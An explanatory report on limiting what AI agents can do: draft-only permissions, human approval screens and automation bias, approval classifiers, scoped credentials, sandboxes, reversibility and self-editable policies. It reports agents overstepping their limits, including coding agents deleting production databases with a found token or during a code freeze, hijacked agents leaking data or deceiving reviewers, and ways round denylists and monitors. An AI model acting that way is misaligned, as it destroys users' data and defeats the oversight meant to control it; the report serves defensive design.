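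GitHub separates drafting from finalising in Copilot cloud agent, its coding agent. The agent can push changes to a single branch, usually a new one created for the task. It can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Only people with write access to the repository can assign it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else.

On GitHub, a person who asks an agent for a change can approve the resulting pull request, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number. Without this rule, a programmer could have the agent write a change and then approve it as if it were a colleague's. In PromptQL's product, by contrast, actions wait for approval from the person who asked for them. That may be enough for filing a ticket in that person's own name, but they are only confirming their own request, and no second person checks it.

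GitHub's protection also depends on the repository's settings, since the rule about required approvals has no effect in a repository that requires none. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in September that lets administrators count an approval from Copilot's reviewing function towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The approval lapses when somebody pushes new changes, which has much the same effect as a digest. The announcement does not exclude pull requests written by Copilot's coding agent. If the option applies to those as well, Copilot could both write and approve a change in a repository that requires one approval, leaving a person only to merge it.

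### Email: drafting without sending

A company may want an agent to draft replies to suppliers' questions but have a person send them. Gmail's permissions can't enforce this, because none of the scopes Google lists allows managing drafts without also allowing sending. Google describes the `gmail.compose` scope as "Manage drafts and send emails," and its reference for `users.drafts.send`, the call that sends an existing draft, lists that scope as sufficient. Another scope, `gmail.send`, lets a program send email without managing drafts.

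The `gmail.compose` permission allows an agent to send email as well as draft it, so an instruction to write only drafts is the only thing preventing the agent from sending. A company can enforce the limit by giving the Gmail credential to a small service that offers the agent one tool, `create_draft`. A clerk then opens the draft in Gmail and sends it. If the service also lets the agent update drafts, the text can change after the clerk reads it but before they send it, so the service should either refuse updates or make a new draft each time.

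Microsoft separates drafting mail from sending it. The permission *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an application create, read, update and delete mail that a user can access, and its description expressly excludes sending. But the permission covers far more than drafts, so an agent that has it can, for example, delete a supplier's warning about forged invoices.

A hijacked agent may also be able to rewrite old messages, for now. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announced that from 31 December applications will need a higher permission, with an administrator's consent, to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that isn't a draft. Until then, the agent could put a forged account number into an email that a supplier sent months ago, and a clerk who checked the payment against that email would find that they matched.

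### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signatures for a similar purpose when agents shop online. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, its current specification, assumes that the shopping agent may itself be an attacker. If the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The merchant signs the final checkout, which contains what the user is buying.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one for the merchant and one for the payment. A hash ties both to the merchant's signed checkout.
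3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the user, and she signs them.
4. The provider of the payment credential, such as a card token, checks the payment mandate and releases the credential.
5. The merchant checks that the hash in its mandate matches the checkout it signed, and the payment goes ahead.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

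A payment mandate works like staging with approval by digest, except that other companies check the approval. The signed mandate names the payee and the amount, so an agent that changes either one invalidates the signature.

When the user is absent, drafting and finalising are no longer separate, because the agent finalises the purchase itself. The user signs "open" mandates in advance that state only constraints, and the agent later signs the "closed" mandates for a particular purchase with its own key. The constraints work like the amount limits and budgets in a service contract. In the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant and lasts an hour, and the agent commits $199 thirteen seconds later. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant that is unsure it can supply what the user wants can still require her to come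 back and confirm.

AP2's protection against double payments has improved but is incomplete. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), written in February about an earlier version, found that AP2 did not require anyone to reject a mandate that had already been used for a payment. By August, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, listed single use of closed mandates among the protocol's security requirements. AP2 also forbids the agent to create overlapping mandates until it receives an error receipt. An honest agent therefore waits after a timeout, because a timeout produces no such receipt.

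A hijacked agent could use one open mandate to sign two different purchases. A check for reused closed mandates would not catch this, because both closed mandates would be new. Somebody has to count the purchases made under the open mandate, and the credential provider is the natural choice because it receives a payment mandate before it issues each credential.

The specification is also still rough in places. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If a user's software records a $200 limit as 20000, meaning cents, and a verifier reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times the user's limit.

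Few people depend on AP2 so far. Lumar, a company that tracks such standards, classed its adoption as "early pilots" in July and knew of no verified production use by third parties. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it.

### When a draft is already an effect

PromptQL's guide advises letting agents draft without approval because drafting publishes nothing. UT Austin is more careful. It classes a draft pull request as a shared effect, a step above edits on the agent's own machine, and the default control is to notify others. The difference matters because other people and programs can react to a draft before anyone releases it.

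Automated jobs are the clearest case of a draft taking effect before anyone has approved it. GitHub Actions can run tests and other programs whenever somebody pushes code, and GitHub warns that these workflows may have access to secrets such as passwords. If a workflow starts when an agent pushes a draft, the unread code may run with those secrets and send them elsewhere. By default, workflows triggered by GitHub's Copilot coding agent wait until a person with write access has looked at the changes and clicked a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove that step to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The agent's drafts can then run without review, though the agent still can't merge anything.

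A draft can also leak data to anyone who can open it. In Willison's example of the agent that published private code, the proposed change itself exposed the code, and rejecting it afterwards would not have made the code private again. Similarly, if the accounting system notifies the supplier that a payment is being prepared, the supplier may ship the next order because it expects to be paid.

Some drafts tie up a limited resource. An unfinished order, for example, may reserve forty boxes of paper that another customer then can't buy. The accounts-payable contract has the same weakness because it counts rejected drafts towards the daily total. A hijacked agent can use up the 20,000-euro limit with bogus drafts and block every genuine payment until the limit frees up.

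Finally, a draft may take effect because a person or system treats it as finished. A colleague might copy figures from a draft report into a presentation, or the accounting system might release all queued payments at five o'clock unless somebody objects. In the second case, the agent in practice finalises its own payments, because they go out without anyone having to approve them.

### A test for draft-only access

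These cases suggest a definition. Let W(s) be everything in state s outside the staging area, and let c₁ … cₙ be any sequence of calls that the agent's credential permits. If nobody releases anything, draft-only access requires

W(run(s, c₁ … cₙ)) = W(run(s, ∅))

The left side is the state of the outside world after the agent's calls, and the right side is its state without them. This condition resembles noninterference, but it concerns what the agent can affect instead of what it can learn. No real system meets it exactly, because even a notice to the approver is an effect. The company therefore has to list the exceptions it accepts. At release, the effect must also be the one in the record that the approver saw.

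An engineer can test an interface against this definition in a trial system, using the agent's own credential:

1. Call every operation that the credential permits, including any that send, schedule, share or merge. The interface fails if one of them completes the action.
2. Leave a draft untouched for longer than any timer in the system. Look for messages, jobs, reservations and automatic releases, and check who can open the draft.
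3. Have somebody approve a draft, change one field and try to release it. The release should fail.
4. Release an approved draft twice, and cut the connection during one attempt. Only one effect should appear.

The documentation already settles much of this for the interfaces above.

| Interface | Can the agent finalise? | What it can do without a release |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's coding agent, default settings | No | Show its changes to everyone who can read the repository |
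| The same agent with automatic workflows | It can't merge | Also run its code, possibly with access to secrets |
| Gmail with `gmail.compose` | Yes | Send email |
| Microsoft mail with `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared` | It can't send | Change or delete existing mail |
| AP2 with the user present | No | Assemble a purchase and ask for a signature |
| AP2 with the user absent | Yes, within the constraints | Buy |

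Newer standards don't necessarily include a draft-only permission level. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, customers using the planned Personal Agent Protocol will choose between read-only and write access for their agents, and limits on specific actions may be added later. A customer who wants her agent to prepare an order but not place it would need a staging service between the agent and the shop to hold the write access.

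## Human approval as the final step: what it adds and when it becomes a formality

At the accounts-payable agent's company, a clerk decides whether to release a payment from the staging area. She may know that half the paper on invoice 2207 arrived wet, or that a colleague agreed a discount by phone. A rule can't use either fact, because neither is in the agent's tool call or the company's records. She can also judge whether the payment makes sense, for example when the supplier is about to go bankrupt and still owes the company a delivery.

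### What the reviewer needs to see

An action can look harmless when a reviewer sees it in isolation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse unless she learns what the file contains.

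For a payment, the screen should therefore show at least the following, taken from the company's records and not from the agent's summary:

| What the clerk needs | Example for invoice 2207 |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Release 4,200 euros to the account shown, and nothing else |
| Current state | The invoice is open and no earlier payment exists |
| Reason for asking | The invoice has no purchase order |
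| Source of each value | The amount comes from the invoice, the account from the supplier register |
| Consequences | The money leaves today, and the bank may be unable to recover it |

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four screens, and each person judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
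|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95 per cent credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see.

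Programmers often get less information than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed the command but not how it would affect the files.

### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

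A company can't ask for this much attention to every action, so it has to decide which ones deserve it. UT Austin sorts actions into five tiers by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo the actions. The last column applies the tiers to an accounts department.

| Tier | UT Austin's examples | Default control | Accounts department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read code, inspect logs | Automatic, with limited credentials | Read an invoice |
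| Local and reversible | Edit a working copy, run tests | Automatic, with a list of changes and clean-up | Sort a private spreadsheet |
| Shared and reversible | Draft pull request, staged object | Notify others, under a stable identity | Prepare a payment |
| External and consequential | Send email, publish grades, deploy software | A person approves the exact action | Release a payment |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Delete the payment history |

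An action's approval tier depends on its impact, not on how hard it is to program, since deleting a database may take one line of code. The same operation can also belong in different tiers. If the company overpays a regular supplier, it can deduct the difference from the next invoice, but money sent to a forger is probably gone. A first payment to a new account may therefore need two approvers even if it is small.

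Finer categories would capture more of these differences, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that a very fine scale becomes a burden to maintain, while a coarse one blocks safe actions. Commercial products use few levels. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

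### The arithmetic of attention

The accounts-payable agent handles 3,000 invoices a month, or about 150 per working day. If a person had to approve each reading and each payment, they would get about 300 requests a day. At two minutes each, these would take about ten hours.

| What goes to a person | Requests a day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading and every payment | 300 | 10 hours |
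| Only payments, which are hard to reverse | 150 | 5 hours |
| Only unusual payments, if one in ten is unusual | 15 | 30 minutes |

The clerk could spend five minutes on each of 15 requests and finish in an hour and a quarter. Handling all 300 in the same time would leave her 15 seconds for each, less than the median time volunteers spent on the barest screen in Hossain and colleagues' test.

The drawback of the last row is that the other 135 payments go out because they satisfy the rules, without anyone looking at them first. The company would have to change the contract to let the agent finalise routine payments, perhaps only below 500 euros and only to accounts it has paid before. The test for "unusual" should be a strict rule, like the contract's hold on invoices without a purchase order.

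### How well people review agents

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, was a concern long before AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable systems less closely.

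Figures from coding agents suggest the same habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

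In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with a classifier.

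People do better when they expect to make decisions, but they still don't do well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3 per cent of these overreaching actions. Some may have welcomed the extra help, though. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport, and inattention is unlikely to explain that.

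In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. The participants fixed 10 of 36 such faults (28 per cent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed to fix a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

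A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to do realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate to hire, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed that something was wrong.

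### Fewer prompts, better prompts and approved plans

Fewer prompts save time but don't necessarily make people more careful. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. Their overall blocking rate for such actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison was not fully randomised. It still suggests that a company should put firm prohibitions in the contract rather than leave them to a later prompt.

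Better prompts can also make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's work on 12 people. With it, they found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

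A person can also approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests, so they seem either to read plans more carefully or to have more opinions about them. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later call. "Pay this week's paper invoices" may be a sensible plan even if one of the account numbers is wrong. Plan approval therefore works best when a person judges the purpose and the gateway checks every call against the approved suppliers and amounts.

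### Sampling and second approvers

A company can also let routine payments go and check a random sample afterwards. Suppose 1 per cent of the month's 3,000 payments are wrong and the clerk checks 150 of them carefully. The chance that at least one wrong payment is in her sample is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

Sampling is useful for finding recurring problems with the agent. It is poor protection against a single forged invoice, which has only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample and will already have been paid by the time someone reviews it. The company can check its reviewers the same way, by adding test requests that they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

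Two approvers help less than one might expect. If each catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.254

or about a quarter, for twice the work. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if both look at the same misleading screen, or if the second approves because the first did. It would help more to give them different jobs. One could compare the payment with the delivery record while the other phones the supplier about a new account number.

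### Classifiers in place of prompts

Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier model in a setting called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project skip the classifier. For most other actions, such as shell commands, it assesses whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

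The published error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |

With 300 requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would mean about one needless block a day. The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain because it comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might interpret "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

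Auto mode did far worse in an outside test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026, used tasks that deliberately left the target or scale of the action unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The scenarios were much harder than ordinary work, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the test shows the risk of exempting a whole type of action as safe.

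Classifiers can do better if they are given an action's effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, run each shell command in an isolated copy of the project, report its effects to a second model, and keep the changes only if that model approves. The agent caused harm in 6.7 per cent of 682 tasks, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent under six existing systems. This wouldn't work for a bank transfer, which can't be tried out first.

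For coding, the evidence favours a classifier over a tired person clicking through prompts, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A payment agent also needs other checks, such as the provenance rules described earlier. These can identify whether an account number came from the supplier register or a forged email, which Anthropic's classifier can't do because it doesn't receive tool results.

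### Authority that expires

Approval of an agent's general authority can also become outdated. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the finance-software company Basware proposes three levels of authority. An agent first only recommends, then acts within set limits while people review exceptions, and finally works alone within tested limits. If its accuracy falls, it moves back down. A company can add an end date to each level, so that the agent returns to full review unless somebody renews its authority.

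A quarterly renewal demands far less attention than 300 prompts a day, but the manager needs evidence to base it on. If the clerk checks 150 random payments a month and finds no errors for three months, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/450, or 0.7 per cent. Up to about 60 of the quarter's 9,000 payments could still be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether managers refuse renewals when the figures are bad, and they can come to approve renewals as routinely as permission prompts.

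### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

Critics argue that approval often protects the company more than its customers or its money. The agent prepares the action and the company sets the pace, but any mistake is recorded under the name of the clerk who approved it. The Basware executive warns that a reviewer with hundreds of recommendations to check becomes "just a signature the agent collects". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe an "illusion of accountability" when people can't effectively check the work they are supposed to oversee.

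The counterargument is that these faults come from badly designed approval. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen was organised around the consequence as when it gave only a short description. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sets conditions for real oversight, including independent evidence, a checkpoint before the consequences and the power to stop the action. It also distinguishes stopping an action from holding an organisation accountable for it. A signature helps only with accountability, and it may assign responsibility to the wrong person.

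The reply is convincing if the clerk has 15 unusual payments to review and the authority to refuse them, but not if she has 300 requests and an hour. Her employer could have worked out in advance that she wouldn't be able to read them in that time, so responsibility for a missed error should lie mainly with whoever set the workload.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems, requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

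Under the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

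After a delay adopted in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as machinery (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants generally would be.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, and a warning about automation bias may achieve little. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their own results, the participants fixed more of the hidden faults, but their average confidence on the tasks with those faults fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five. Showing reviewers which errors they missed may therefore improve oversight more than asking them to be careful.

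## Limiting what an agent may alter, including its own rules

A clerk who approves payments relies on the company's records, so her review is worth little if an accounts-payable agent can change a supplier's bank details. If the agent can change the approval settings, it may not need her approval at all. The company therefore has to protect both its data and the rules that bind the agent.

### Two deleted databases

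In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent's connection to the database still accepted deletions. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. The agent had no separate copy to experiment on, so its mistake affected live data.

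Replit now gives each published app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who overlooks a question about a renamed column can still lose the data in it.

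In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026.

1. Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match.
2. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.
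3. It found an API token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` call. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately.

Railway published its own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. Two protections were therefore missing: a narrower credential and a delay on API deletions.

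Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be narrowed, while Abdelwahab points out that narrower ones existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. They may both be partly right. Railway can restrict a token to a workspace, project or environment, but not to particular actions there, so a token for managing production domains could apparently still have deleted production data. Only Railway's OAuth connections, designed for third-party apps, offer finer permissions.

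Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also applied the 48-hour delay to its API.

### Limits from coarse to fine

A company can restrict writing at several layers, and most agents need more than one.

| Layer | What it stops | What it lets through |
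|---|---|---|
| No write credential | Every direct change to that system | Changes made with another credential the agent finds |
| Database role | Operations and tables outside the role | Wrong values in permitted tables |
| File-system and network sandbox | Writes outside certain folders, connections to other sites | Deletion inside those folders, harmful requests to permitted sites |
| Separate copy or branch | Direct changes to live data | Bad changes that somebody later merges |
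| Field-level write list | Changes to any other field | False values in a permitted field |
| Numeric cap | Large changes | Many small changes, or one small but harmful change |

Suppose the company also wants the accounts-payable agent to write notes on invoices. In the database system PostgreSQL, an administrator could set up the agent's role like this:

```
GRANT SELECT ON invoices, purchase_orders TO ap_agent;
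GRANT UPDATE (internal_note) ON invoices TO ap_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON payment_drafts TO ap_agent;
```

The role can read two tables, change one field and add drafts. It can't delete an invoice or change its amount, and it can't delete the table if a different role owns it. But a single statement could still blank the notes on every invoice. A tool that changes one invoice per call would prevent that, and the gateway could also limit the number of calls.

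A cap on the size of a change needs a fixed starting point. If the agent may move an invoice's due date by up to seven days, the obvious rule compares the new date with the current one. The agent could then move the date by seven days ten times. The rule should instead use the original date:

|d_new − d_original| ≤ 7 days

A separate copy gives the agent more freedom, because its mistakes stay in the copy until somebody merges them. Turso, a database company, describes how its AgentFS software provides such a copy without duplicating every file. The agent sees the original files until it changes one. The software copies that file to a separate layer and makes the change there. If the agent deletes a file, the software adds a marker that hides it and leaves the original alone.

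The copy has to be separate from the live files, though. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave his live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folder-like links, and these led back to the live files. While cleaning up the copy, the agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. This account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less well documented than the PocketOS case, where both the customer and the host described what happened.

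### Why a command shell is hard to limit

A tool such as `add_invoice_note(invoice_id, text)` has only two arguments. An engineer can read its code and confirm that it only adds a note to one invoice. The main remaining risk is that a hijacked agent could write misleading text, such as "Supplier confirmed new bank details by phone", so the accounting system should label the note as written by the agent.

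A command shell can start almost any program on the computer from a line of text. If the company blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still use `find` with its delete option, write a short Python script or overwrite the files with nothing. An agent may do this without bad intent, by trying another command after one is refused.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows that the text of a command doesn't reliably identify the program it runs. Users can list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code matches each entry against the command's text. The pattern `docker *` matches a direct call to Docker, a program for running software in containers, but not a script that calls Docker or a command that uses its full path, `/usr/local/bin/docker`. A missed match here safely keeps the command in the sandbox, but with a list of forbidden commands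 it would let the command run.

Limiting effects at the operating system level is more reliable. If a process has no permission to write to a folder, it cannot write there, whichever command it uses. Anthropic notes that its sandbox limits also cover the scripts and programs that a command starts.

Some tools fall between these extremes because they perform one operation but take a complex argument. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents `apply_infra`, a tool that applies a prepared plan for changing servers and other infrastructure. The policy accepts only registered plans and rejects any whose file name ends in `-destroy.plan`. But a registered plan named `cleanup.plan` would pass even if it deleted servers. A safer rule would inspect the plan's list of deletions. The sample code also doesn't ensure that the plan it runs is the one the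 policy approved, a gap that the article partly acknowledges.

Vendors are narrowing some tools after incidents like these. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of the database toolkit Prisma no longer has a reset command. That removes an easy way to wipe a database by mistake, but an agent whose database login allows deletion can still send the delete command itself. Abdelwahab claims that the predefined tools on Railway's MCP server make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Those tools wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent bypassed such tools and called the API with a token it had found.

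### What two coding agents allow by default

Coding agents need a shell for much of their work, so their developers rely on sandboxes. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have considerably different sandbox defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes those for Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
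| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Current workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | A new domain needs approval | Off |
| When the task needs more access | The agent may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after approval | Codex asks for approval |

With the sandbox off, Claude Code relies on permission checks. In Manual mode, it asks before its file tools read or write outside the working folder, but Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt. Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's file tools and the MCP servers it starts run outside it. If a missing program prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox should change that setting so that Claude Code refuses to start.

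Codex starts out stricter, but it also has exceptions for tools outside the shell. It always asks before calling an MCP tool whose description marks it as destructive. That rule depends on the developer marking the tool, and most of the tools that Shi and colleagues examined had no safety annotations.

Codex's default would have blocked the PocketOS call unless the user approved network access. Claude Code's sandbox would have prompted the user to approve Railway's domain the first time the agent tried to reach it. But a user working on a Railway project might well have approved the domain earlier, and the network rule would then have allowed the deletion, because it checks the destination, not the operation. Inside the workspace, both sandboxes let the agent delete ordinary project files.

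### Making changes reversible

Since every layer lets some mistakes through, the company also needs ways to undo them. These have to exist before the mistake happens.

Versioned records keep the old value whenever somebody changes a field, so if the agent changes a due date, the company can restore the earlier one. To recover from larger mistakes, a system can save its whole state at intervals. Replit's checkpoints include the code, the settings and the contents of the database, so a user can return all of them to the same moment. Neon, which supplied databases to Replit, typically kept their history for up to seven days. But restoring a whole database is a poor way to fix one wrong field, because going back to last night's version also removes every genuine invoice that staff entered this morning.

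Delayed deletion hides data for a fixed time before erasing it. The delay has to be longer than people need to notice and react. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. With Railway's new 48-hour delay, data that an agent deletes at five on Friday is erased at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Replit allows seven days to recover a production database that a user has removed. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or erase the hidden data before it ends.

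Backups help only if the agent's credential can't delete them. Crane found that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Either way, the customer couldn't get a recent backup when he needed it. A company can avoid this by storing copies under a separate account and regularly practising a restore.

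When a change has spread to other systems, restoring one database does not undo it. After PocketOS restored its old backup, some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. The usual remedy is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Accountants have long corrected a wrong entry by posting an opposite entry, which leaves both in the record.

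| Agent's action | Possible remedy | What the remedy can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a due date | Restore the earlier version | A reminder already sent to the supplier |
| Deletes an invoice | Cancel the deletion during the delay | Decisions made while the invoice was missing |
| Books a cost to the wrong department | Post an opposite entry | Reports that used the wrong figure |
| Orders too much paper | Cancel or return the order | Shipping costs and the supplier's time |
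| Emails confidential prices to a competitor | Ask the competitor to delete them | The competitor's knowledge of the prices |

The last row has no technical remedy. Software can delay an email for ten minutes or recall it from an unread mailbox, but it can't make a person forget an email they have read. Controls on such actions therefore have to apply beforehand, through the release step or a ban. Rollback justifies giving an agent more freedom only when the effects of its actions stay inside systems the company can restore. Codex's defaults partly reflect this, since it recommends read-only access in folders without version control.

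### Protecting the rules themselves

An agent that can edit its own rules has no fixed limit. Let P₀ be its current policy and Allow(P) the set of actions that a policy P permits. If some permitted actions change the policy, the agent's real authority is

A* = ⋃ Allow(P), for every P in Reach(P₀)

Reach(P₀) contains P₀ and every policy the agent can bring about through permitted steps. If the agent can freely edit the policy file, one of those policies permits everything, so an auditor who reads the 5,000-euro limit in P₀ learns only what the agent can do before its next edit.

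An agent gains no permissions if it can only tighten its policy. Every policy it can reach permits a subset of what P₀ permits, so A* is no larger than Allow(P₀). The company could therefore let the agent lower its own payment limit when it detects a suspicious invoice, provided that only a person can raise the limit again. A hijacked agent could still use this power to stop its own work.

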